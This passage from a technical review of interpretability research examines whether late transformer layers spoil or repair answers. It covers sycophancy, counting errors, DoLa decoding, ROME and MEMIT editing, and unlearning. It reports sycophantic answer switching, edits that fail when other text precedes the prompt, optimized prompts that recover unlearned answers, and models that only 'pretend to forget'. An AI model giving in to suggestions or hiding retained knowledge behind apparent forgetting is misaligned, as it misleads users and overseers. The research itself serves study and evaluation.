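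Reasoning protected correct answers in five of the six models, but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) more sycophantic. The professor's suggestion also persuaded most of the models much more than the user's did, whereas Wang and colleagues found that claims of expertise hardly mattered. Their main test used a different kind of prompt, in which users claimed the expertise for themselves.

For the three open models, Feng and colleagues trained tuned lenses and measured the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the suggested one. Just before the first word of the response, Qwen showed little preference between the two in the early and middle layers. In later layers, the original answer rose sharply if there was no suggestion, but if there was one, the suggested answer was ahead at the last layer. The tuned lens gave roughly the same result as the logit lens. Asking for step-by-step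 reasoning shifted the scores towards the original answer before the model had written anything.

They then divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and repeated the measurement at each. When an immediate answer would have been sycophantic but the reasoned one was not, the preference moved steadily from the suggested answer back to the original. When reasoning made the model sycophantic, the preference moved the other way. In that second case, the suggested answer does displace a correct one that was initially preferred, but the change happens over many tokens of text that the model has written. Removing a late layer's contribution at the final token would not necessarily undo it, because the earlier text would still be in the model's input.

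The written reasoning seldom shows what happened. When it led a model away from the suggestion, it usually didn't mention the suggestion. When a model gave in on a question with a definite answer, the most common flaw was inconsistency, where the text supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly gave the suggested one. Feng and colleagues averaged their layer readings over all responses of each type, so the layer at which these switches occur remains unclear.

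## Do the last layers spoil right answers or repair wrong ones?

When a prompt contains nothing misleading, the last layers sometimes replace a right answer and sometimes correct a wrong one, but neither seems to explain most errors. The best example of spoiling is a 3-billion-parameter model that miscounts repeated words. The best evidence of repair comes from short prompts whose answer depends on a word such as "not", but even there the correction often happens near the middle of the network. When models get ordinary facts wrong, the right answer often already has too little support when the last quarter of the layers begins.

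### Where a factual answer forms

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four instruction-tuned models 2,256 questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. The questions shared 62 possible answers. For each answer and layer, Rana computed a centroid by averaging the last-position vectors of all the questions to which the model had given that answer. Rana then checked how often the vector for a question about a new subject was nearest the centroid of the answer the model went on to give.

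| Model | Layer of the jump | Relative depth | Share one layer earlier | Share at the jump | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 of 28 | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 16 | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% |

Shuffling the answers gave shares of only 6% to 8%. The jump was much smaller for questions about sports than for those about countries, cities and languages.

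To test whether the models use these positions, Rana took questions the models had answered wrongly and shifted the vector at one layer by the right answer's centroid minus the given answer's. Before the jump, the shift corrected at most 1% of answers. At 90% of depth it corrected 83% to 97%, while random shifts of the same length corrected 2% to 4%. Late layers could therefore overwrite an answer, but they would have to write a large vector, since the shifts at that depth were 42% to 49% as long as the vector they were added to.

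The readings suggest that late layers seldom introduce a wrong answer. At the jump, 67% to 83% of vectors were already closest to the answer the model would give, and at 90% of depth, 86% to 94% were. These figures pool right and wrong answers, so some errors could still arise later.

The most likely members of that group are near misses, in which the model answers the open question wrongly but picks the right option in multiple choice. For near misses, the right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 among the candidates at the jump, compared with 4 to 8 for other errors. Where the median was 1, the vector lay nearest the right answer in at least half of the model's near misses, yet the model gave a different answer. Later layers may have changed the answer in those cases. But the reading is imprecise at that layer, where 17% to 33% of all vectors lie nearest to something other than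 the final answer.

Answers appear later when researchers look for them as output tokens. In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) studied models from five families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found that 26.8% to 93.4% of correct answers never entered the top ten predictions at intermediate layers. Most correct answers emerged after 80% of the model's depth. Rana's method doesn't need the answer to be in token form, and its results barely changed after Rana removed the directions that write the answers' names. So an answer that becomes visible late in a lens may have formed much earlier, and a lens that never shows the right answer at intermediate layers can't show later layers overriding it.

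Late layers can also reduce a right answer's lead without eliminating it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracks the right answer's average score through the layers of six Pythia models. In the four smaller models, the score peaked at an intermediate layer and then declined, but in the two largest (6.9 and 12 billion parameters) it peaked at the last layer.

### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that models work out how many times a letter occurs in a word and that the last layers then suppress the result. They tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

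The models did little better than that. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma answered "1" almost every time, and Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers about evenly over the three counts regardless of the word. Instruction-tuned versions mostly alternated between "1" and "2" and reached around 40%.

Probes did far better. Datta and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each letter and layer. At the last token of the word, the probes found the right count more than 80% of the time at most layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the probes' accuracy in Qwen 2.5 3B stayed below 80% at every layer.

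They then used the logit lens to follow the gap

Δp = P(answer given) − P(right count)

on about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the late widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP.

These numbers are weaker evidence of suppression than they look, because displacement would widen the gap too. The gap also has to grow somewhere, because the prompts were chosen from those the model gets wrong. In early layers the lens gives both answers almost no probability, and by the end the model's wrong answer must be more probable than the right one. Only the place where the gap grows is informative, and its growth does not show that the right count was ever ahead.

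Using activation patching, Datta and colleagues found some evidence that a late attention head pushes Qwen 2.5 3B away from the right count. They took activations from prompts on which the model leaned towards the right count and copied them into its runs on altered prompts. Copying this head's output moved the model away from that count by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. They place the head in the final layer but label it layer 32, although the model has 36 layers.

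The larger difficulty is that a probe can report the right count even if the model never computes it. A model that stores the spelling of "apple" has the information needed to count the p's, and a probe trained on labelled examples can learn to count them from that information. Since the models answer near chance, their behaviour gives no independent evidence that they do the counting.

Datta and colleagues considered a standard check, the control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and see whether the probe can learn those labels too. They decided against it because no word in the test set occurred in training, so the probe could not have memorized the answers. But the probe could still have learned to turn spelling into counts, which would work just as well on new words. They also found that the probe could decode the count whether or not the model answered correctly.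 They take this to mean that the model fails to use a count it has computed, but a probe that worked out the count from spelling would give the same result.

One could separate the two explanations by training a probe to predict the number of p's in the word from prompts that ask about a different letter. If the probe did equally well, it would be reading the word's spelling rather than an answer to the question.

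### Counting repeated words

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) gives a clearer example of a late override. Venkatesh asked five instruction-tuned models how many times "apple" appeared in a space-separated list that repeated it ten times. Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B answered correctly. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered "8", and Llama 3.2 3B answered "14". In the three models that failed, the logit lens prediction settled on the wrong number at 86% to 93% of depth, and an MLP made the change each time.

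In Llama 3.2 3B, the lens shows that the MLP in layer 22 wrote "14", layer 24 changed it to "10", and the MLP in layer 26 changed it back to "14". Venkatesh repeated the test with lists of other lengths, and also replaced the output of layer 26's MLP with its average over prompts that list ten different words.

| Words in the list | Top number before layer 26's MLP | Top number after it | Final answer with the MLP's output averaged |
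|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 13 |

With ten words, the right number was ahead until a late MLP replaced it with a wrong one, which is a late override. The other rows make it less certain that the MLP overrode a count. Before the MLP, the top number was also "10" for lists of 11 and 12, so the model may have been moving from one default answer to another, and the first happened to be right for a list of ten. But averaging the MLP's output brought the answer to within one of the true length in all four cases, which suggests that some information about length does reach the output without the MLP's interference.

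Llama 3.2 1B fits the account less well. Before its decisive MLP in layer 14, the top number was "12" for every list of 8 to 15 words, and afterwards it was "8". When Venkatesh set that MLP's output to zero, lists of 9 to 11 words still gave "8" and lists of 12 and 15 gave "16". The MLP had replaced one wrong number with another, and removing it did not recover the count. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the lens can't track the right answer because the model writes "10" as two tokens.

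Venkatesh also reports that linear probes explained more than 99% of the variance in the count from the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B onwards. But each probe had only 13 prompts, which differed only in how many times they repeated the word. Longer lists made the prompts longer, so a probe that detects the position of the last token would score just as well. A fairer test would vary the length of the instructions independently of the list.

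The MLP in layer 26 has this effect only under narrow conditions. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, Llama 3.2 3B counted correctly and that MLP pushed towards the right answer. The model also answered "10" when asked "how many" instead of being told to count. The 1B model made the error with words and single letters but counted a list of ones or zeros correctly. Most of these layer measurements come from a single prompt per condition.

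### How a readable answer can lose without suppression

Ruscio and Thompson studied wrong answers to PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. They describe the outcome with a single number, the selection margin:

M = z(right) − z(rival)

Both terms are last-layer logits. The first is for the right answer's first token, and the second is for the highest-scoring other token that contains a letter or digit. The model picks the right token when M is positive.

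As described earlier, the right answer was "readable" in the middle layers in many of the failures. To count as readable, the right token must outscore up to eight other answers to the same type of question. The comparison uses each token's best score anywhere between 40% and 90% of depth. The eight may not include the token that eventually wins. If the right answer is "Rome", the model says "Paris", and the comparison set contains "Milan" but not "Paris", then "Rome" can count as readable even if "Paris" scored higher in those layers.

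| | "Rome" | "Milan" | "Paris" | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 4 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Last layer | 9 | 6 | 10 | −1 |

"Rome" counts as readable because it scores higher than "Milan". It still loses to "Paris", which has slightly more support at every stage. Later layers didn't suppress "Rome", since its score more than doubles by the last layer, and they didn't override it, since it was never ahead of "Paris".

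To see how much support the right answer lacked, Ruscio and Thompson split each logit into two factors:

z(token) = support × length of the token's unembedding vector

A token's support is how far the final vector extends in that token's direction. One experiment raised the right answer's support in each failure to its median level in the model's own successes. In eight Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this put the right first token ahead in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures. Lowering the rival's support to its typical level in successes did so in only 2.6% to 7.6%, and a random shift of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. The edit was less effective in Qwen3 base models, where it recovered 47.0% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85.4% at 14 billion.

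So in most failures, adding a normal amount of support for the right answer is enough to make the model choose it, while removing support from the rival rarely is. But making this edit requires knowing the right answer, and the result doesn't show whether earlier layers never supplied the missing support or late layers removed it.

Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. When readability was judged by the logit lens, the readable failures recovered less often in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. If late layers had cancelled an almost finished answer, the readable failures should have been the easiest to recover.

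A general preference for common words accounts for part of the missing margin. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final vectors of all questions and calculated the margin that this average alone would produce. The average favoured the wrong token in 66.9% to 82.1% of failures, and its scores were higher for more common tokens. But when they removed the direction associated with word frequency, only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures recovered.

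The most direct evidence about depth comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. Ruscio and Thompson took the last-position vector from the successful run as it entered the last quarter of the layers and copied it into the failing run. The right first token came out ahead in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases, compared with at most 12.0% when the vector came from a different question. The last quarter therefore usually preserved a well-supported answer, even though its attention heads could still attend to the prompt that had led to the error. In most pairs, the failing run had already gone wrong before the last quarter. The samples are small, with 18 to 45 pairs per model.

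The outputs of the last quarter's MLPs also carry support for the right answer, so copying only those outputs recovered 50.0% to 90.0%. But copying the outputs of middle components, equal in number to the last quarter's attention and MLP blocks combined, recovered 38.9% to 74.2%, so the support does not come only from the late layers.

A correct first token also often fails to produce a correct answer. When Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit during generation, the right first token appeared in 82.7% to 92.5% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%. The model continues without further edits after the first token, and an opening shared by several answers, such as a first name, can lead to the wrong person. Studies that score only the first token, as most in this field do, therefore overestimate how many answers a late intervention would correct.

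### A model that always says yes

An answer can even remain through every layer and still be missing from the model's replies. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether Qwen3 0.6B (2025) could tell if a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the other half each contained one edit that made them wrong. The model output "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

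A linear probe on layer 18 ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, on types of argument that were not in its training data. Later layers seem to have kept much of this information. Villuri and colleagues found that the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO" in the model's own output ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, without any probe or training.

The model failed because its cutoff was too low. It outputs "YES" whenever the difference is above zero, and the difference was above zero on all 1,200 trials, averaging 4.6 standard deviations too high. Villuri and colleagues raised the cutoff to about 2.9, which increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. They fitted the cutoff on 29 types of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this so that each type was held out once.

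This is a readout failure, because the output scores kept most of the information that separates valid from invalid conclusions and were only shifted by a constant towards "YES". If a late override had erased the verdict, the output's AUROC would have been close to 0.5, and no cutoff could have helped. Some information was lost before the output, since the probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher, but in the 8-billion-parameter model the difference was only 0.008. Villuri and colleagues did not trace which layers add the shift. Late components may well do so, but if they add about the same amount for valid and invalid conclusions, the scores still separate the two and a different cutoff can recover the verdict.

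Two more results support this account. Adding four worked examples to the prompt cut the average offset from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations and brought accuracy to about 82%, while largely preserving the order of the trials. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). The untuned 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, so training to follow instructions did not create the offset.

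The scores may overstate how much the verdict is a logical judgement. A probe still reached 0.82 when Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so much of the signal was in the conclusion itself. But for conclusions that rearranged the same words, the probe fell from 0.92 with the premises to 0.59 without them.

Correcting the cutoff also has limits. When the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's output sometimes ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards (AUROC 0.03), which no cutoff could fix. On a task that required following an ant's moves across a grid, there was almost nothing to recover for longer paths, since the output scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58.

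The same test would be useful for letter counting, where Qwen often answers "1", much like a constant "YES". If the score of "2" relative to "1" is higher for words that contain the letter twice, a fixed correction would recover some of the counts, and there would be less reason to think that the last MLPs suppress them.

### Wrong answers that later layers correct

In the opposite case, repair, a model leans towards a wrong answer in the middle of the network and ends on the right one. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, looked for repair in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 278 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair differed only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer. For example, visitors might be permitted to enter a room in one prompt but not in the other, with "allowed" and "forbidden" as the possible answers. Nearly all the models answered almost every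 pair correctly.

For each prompt, Deng used the logit lens to calculate the margin of one answer over the other at every layer, then subtracted the margins of the two prompts:

DiD(layer) = margin(prompt A) − margin(prompt B)

The difference-in-differences (DiD) cancels any general preference for one of the words. Deng's "wrong-dip" is the farthest the DiD curve goes to the side opposite its final sign between 25% and 90% of depth.

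| | Margin of "allowed", visitors may enter | Margin of "allowed", visitors may not enter | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | +3 | +4 | −1 |
| Last layer | +5 | −4 | +9 |

The dip in this invented example is 1. At the middle layer, "allowed" leads in both prompts, and the word "not" has so far made it slightly more likely. A dip therefore means that the middle layers respond to the reversing word in the wrong direction, which is a weaker finding than that they firmly favor the wrong answer in each prompt. Because the dip is the largest excursion over many layers, random fluctuation alone would also produce a small one.

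Deng therefore added a causal check, copying the middle-layer vector into a neutral prompt and letting the model continue. The vector pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The check also showed that the logit lens can greatly exaggerate the dip, which in Llama 3 8B averaged 0.72 by the lens and 0.023 by the causal measure. A tuned lens trained on the test prompts shrank the dip, while one trained on general text restored it, which fits the tuned lens's tendency to hide routine overrides.

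Whether instruction tuning deepens the dip depends on the model family. On the causal measure, the change from base to tuned model was:

| Model | Change in the dip after tuning |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 1.5B | About +0.01, not significant |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B | +0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.03, not significant |

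Deng attributes the differences to training recipes, since the dip grew in one family and shrank in another of similar size. But the families also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the recipe. A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence that training matters. Training Qwen 2.5 1.5B only to give right answers raised its accuracy to 100% and almost tripled the causal dip, from 0.13 to 0.36. Adding a penalty whenever a middle layer favoured the wrong answer gave the same accuracy and a dip of only 0.04. The task therefore doesn't require the detour through the wrong answer, which results from how the model was trained.

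The correction often comes before the last layers. The curve was last on the wrong side at about 34% of depth in the tuned Mistral 7B and at 55% to 59% in the 32B models. When Deng removed the contributions of the last 15% of layers, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on these prompts fell only from 98% to 95%.

The few failures occurred where the theory predicts. Removing the last layers reversed 11.0% of decisions in the third of pairs with the largest dips, and none in the third with the smallest. In a second set of prompts, which tested who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. The last layers do seem necessary for a right answer in this minority of cases.

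The dip also predicted which answers would fail after compression, which makes models smaller or faster. When Deng replaced the weights of late MLPs with simpler approximations, pairs with large dips in the original Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 3B models were three to seven times as likely to fail. Deleting whole late layers gave a similar result in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Storing every weight with fewer bits caused failures that the dip did not predict.

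This pattern is consistent with the last layers repairing answers and structural damage removing that repair, but pruning the middle layers also affected pairs with large dips the most. The dip may therefore mark answers that depend on many layers working together, not just the last few. Either way, a model can pass every test of its output and still give right answers that become wrong when developers compress it. These can include answers about what is permitted or harmful.

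### Contrasting layers to improve factuality

If later layers add facts that earlier ones lack, subtracting the earlier prediction from the later one should make a model more accurate. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, built a decoding method on this idea, and its name is short for "decoding by contrasting layers". For each new token, the method works as follows:

1. It applies the unembedding to a set of earlier layers as well as the last one.
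2. It picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, by a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
3. It discards every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. It scores each remaining token by log(q_final / q_early) and turns the scores into probabilities.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a plausible answer at every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", grows with depth. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 at both layers, "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.3, and no other token passes step 3. The ratios are 1 and 6, so DoLa gives "Olympia" a probability of 6/7, or 0.86, although the model would have output "Seattle" without DoLa.

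DoLa relies on the late layers repairing wrong answers, and it would make things worse when they spoil right ones. If "Olympia" had a probability of 0.6 at the earlier layer and 0.2 at the end, the ratio of its final to its earlier probability would be a third, and DoLa would lower its probability further. Stopping at the earlier layer is the better remedy for that kind of error, as the results of Halawi and colleagues with false examples suggest. Both remedies require knowing whether the late layers are spoiling the answer or repairing it.

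On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Chuang and colleagues reported large gains for the first LLaMA models. The share of probability that LLaMA 7B gave to true answers rose from 40.6% to 63.8%. Accuracy, which depends only on the model's top choice, improved less consistently. It rose from 25.6% to 32.2% in the 7B model, but by less than one point in the 13B and 65B models, and it fell slightly in the 33B model.

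Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families and found a flaw in the original scoring. Chuang and colleagues had summed the log ratios over an answer's tokens without first turning them into probabilities, which can favour or penalize an answer for its length. With the correction, the 63.8% for LLaMA 7B became 52%, still a clear gain. Pythia 6.9B also improved on TruthfulQA. The other eight models gained almost nothing or got worse. In Qwen 2 72B, the share for true answers fell from 63% to 46%.

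Da Silva and colleagues then looked for the pattern that DoLa depends on, in which wrong answers are probable early and the right one catches up later. They found instead that right and wrong answers both had low probabilities until they rose sharply at the same layer. An earlier layer's probabilities are then of little use for telling which answer is wrong, so subtracting them can't help much. This agrees with Rana's finding that an answer, right or wrong, appears within a single layer.

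Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, found that DoLa raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B's top choice on TruthfulQA from 30.8% to 35.1%, and that of Gemma 7B from 31.5% to 36.8%. In their retest, Da Silva and colleagues had measured no change in the same Mistral model. The difference probably comes from the scoring, since Sakai and colleagues followed the evaluation protocol of the original DoLa work.

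They also tried choosing the earlier layer by its attention patterns instead of its predictions. In Mistral 7B, all three of their rules gave 35.0%, about the same as DoLa. In LLaMA 7B, DoLa mostly picked the shallowest layer available, which for TruthfulQA is about halfway through the network. If it hardly matters which layer the method subtracts, the gain probably doesn't come from finding the point where a fact replaces a guess.

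## Do knowledge editing and unlearning remove a fact or block its expression?

Knowledge editing and unlearning mostly block a fact's expression and leave much of the knowledge in the weights. Editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, while unlearning changes them so that it stops giving certain information. The block can lie anywhere from the first third of the network to its last few layers. So when an edited or unlearned model no longer gives the old answer, a late override is only one possible explanation, and there is little direct evidence for it.

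### How a model recalls a fact

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to get from the name to "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find where this happens. It uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the researchers save its activations.
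2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back a saved activation at one token and layer.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, in later layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs add remembered properties to the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then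 copies the information to the end of the prompt.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes the second step as extraction rather than plain copying. When an attention layer's output ranked the right attribute first, that attribute had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's vector. Replacing the vector with a version from an early layer reduced the extraction rate by up to half, so attention depends on what the layers in between have added.

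### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Meng and colleagues used this account to design Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one MLP. They treat the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory that receives a key vector k and returns a value vector Wk. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the vectors that enter W at the last token. The average is the subject's key, k\*.
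2. Search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records how the entries of keys vary together across Wikipedia text. The added matrix has rank one, which means that it can only move outputs along a single direction, Λ. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves by a fraction of the same change:

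shift = (v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

In an invented example with two-entry vectors, C is the identity matrix and W has the rows (3, 2) and (0, 1). The first output entry supports "Seattle", the second supports "Paris", and the researcher chooses v\* = (0, 4).

| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Pike Place Market | (0.1, 1) | (2.3, 1) | (2.0, 1.4) |

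The market's key overlaps slightly with the Space Needle's, so the edit shifts the market's output by a tenth as much, and that output still supports "Seattle". For the Space Needle, the edited matrix no longer returns its old output. But ROME doesn't change any other layer, including any that also contribute to "Seattle".

On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer on almost every edited prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not change, the model preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Each edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a prompt that names Seattle and asks for its landmark needs a separate edit from one that names the landmark and asks for its city.

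ROME edits layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL (38% of depth) and layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J (21%). Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts many facts at once by spreading the change over a range of MLP layers. In GPT-J, it edits six layers, which *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) numbers 3 to 8. Counted from 1, they are layers 4 to 9, or 14% to 32% of depth.

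### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

Meng and colleagues chose the layers where tracing showed the largest average effects, and found that edits also generalized best around those layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the match holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and edited each at several layers with ROME. They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

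rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Tracing a fact to a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. At layer 6 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, although both methods work well.

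ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there may have been little left for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and four variants of the task, such as erasing a known fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

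A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates over five or ten others, whether they come before or after it. The residual stream is a sum, so if six layers each add 0.5 to the score for "Seattle", a seventh that adds 8 to the score for "Paris" outweighs them without changing what they add. Tracing may still correctly show where information travels during recall, but that need not be where an intervention works best. The experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

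Two later studies of unlearning found that the choice of layers matters greatly. *KUDA* (2026) reports that unlearning worked best when it updated layers whose MLPs had a strong causal effect on the knowledge, and that results did not improve steadily with depth. In *QR-Erase* (2026), limiting removal to layers where the target information was concentrated produced more forgetting with less damage. Neither result contradicts Hase and colleagues, who tested whether tracing one fact helps to edit that fact, because these two studies chose layers for a whole body of data. Better forgetting at a layer still doesn't show that the information was stored there, since the layer may be a good place to block information stored elsewhere.

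### Does the old fact survive an edit?

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (*One Mask to Rule Them All*, 2026) found that most ROME and MEMIT edits are easy to reverse. For each model and editing method, they trained a single mask that zeroes some weights of an edited matrix. They trained it on many edits at once to make the old answer more probable than the new one, then applied it to edits of other facts.

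| Model | ROME edits reversed | MEMIT edits reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 70% |

The masks removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the edited matrix. Without the masks, the old answer was ahead in at most 7.2% of cases. A shared mask can't contain the answers for thousands of facts that were absent from its training data, so the old answers must come from the models' own weights.

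The masks show that the old fact remains recoverable, but the surviving copy could be in the edited layer itself. ROME adds a term to the original weight matrix W, so a mask that zeroes the entries where that term is largest may restore W's old response to the subject.

Holmov and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure how much different layers contribute to the answer's logit after an edit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed 4.55, compared with a normal 0.13, and later attention layers also contributed much more than usual. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that one strong signal can outweigh many ordinary ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, the edited layer raised the logit only modestly, and the sharp rise came from attention in layers 19 to 21 of 28, at about 70% of depth. The mask removed these rises. When it was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%,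 so ROME usually depends on the weights that the mask removes.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress the old fact. Their measurements fit displacement at least as well, because they show the new answer gaining support but don't show any component lowering the old answer's score. ROME changes the subject's vector before later attention reads from it, so the old answer may never lead at the end of the prompt, and later layers would then have nothing to override. To decide between these accounts, researchers would need to track both answers' scores at that position through the layers of the edited model.

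They also argue that suppression explains why edits fail to carry over to related facts. But a model that stores a fact separately for each direction, as Meng and colleagues describe, would show some of the same failures even if an edit completely overwrote one copy.

### When the old answer comes back late

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied "superficial editing", in which an edit holds on the original prompt but fails when other text precedes it. In one example, they edited Llama 3 8B Instruct to name Donald Trump as the US president instead of Joe Biden. The edit worked on the original prompt, but when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before it, the model answered "Joe Biden" again.

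The old answer returned in 37% to 62% of the test cases with ROME and MEMIT, depending on the method and the added text. These rates are weak evidence about edits in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which at least one of three editing methods had already failed.

To find where the old answer returns, they copied vectors from the run with the added text into the run without it. Copying at the subject's last token had an effect in the earlier layers, where it lowered the probability of the new answer. In the later layers, copying at the end of the prompt put the old answer ahead of the new one. Attention heads in layers 23 to 31, roughly the last quarter of the network, contributed most to the old answer's return, while MLPs tended to suppress it.

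Zeroing the most prominent heads in the ROME-edited model reduced the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer remained more probable on average with both editing methods in all three models tested. The late heads contribute to the old answer's return but don't fully account for it.

The larger problem is that all the added texts concern the old answer, and two of the three types repeat it. Late heads could therefore be copying "Joe Biden" from the prompt, much as false statements in a prompt can lead an unedited model to a wrong answer. Testing the same prompts with a name that was never the answer would help separate copying from memory.

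A smaller experiment on unlearning largely avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues made Llama 3.2 3B Instruct unlearn some topics by gradient ascent, which trains a model to make chosen text less probable. For questions the model then refused to answer, they used automatic optimization to find added text that would make it answer again, instead of writing the answer into the text themselves. Most of the heads that carried the old answer were again in the later layers. Removing the most important directions from those heads' outputs lowered the answer's probability from 54% to 29%. The sample was only 50 questions, all chosen because the added text had worked.

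### Models trained to say "forgot"

In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) report the unlearning result that looks most like a late override. They trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to forget on instruction. When asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, the model was supposed to reply "forgot" if special markers enclosed "Paris" before the question, but "Paris" if they enclosed "Japan".

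The logit lens showed "Paris" near the end of the prompt in both cases, while "forgot" appeared only in the last layer. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the models keep the right answer through the middle layers and only "pretend to forget" at the end.

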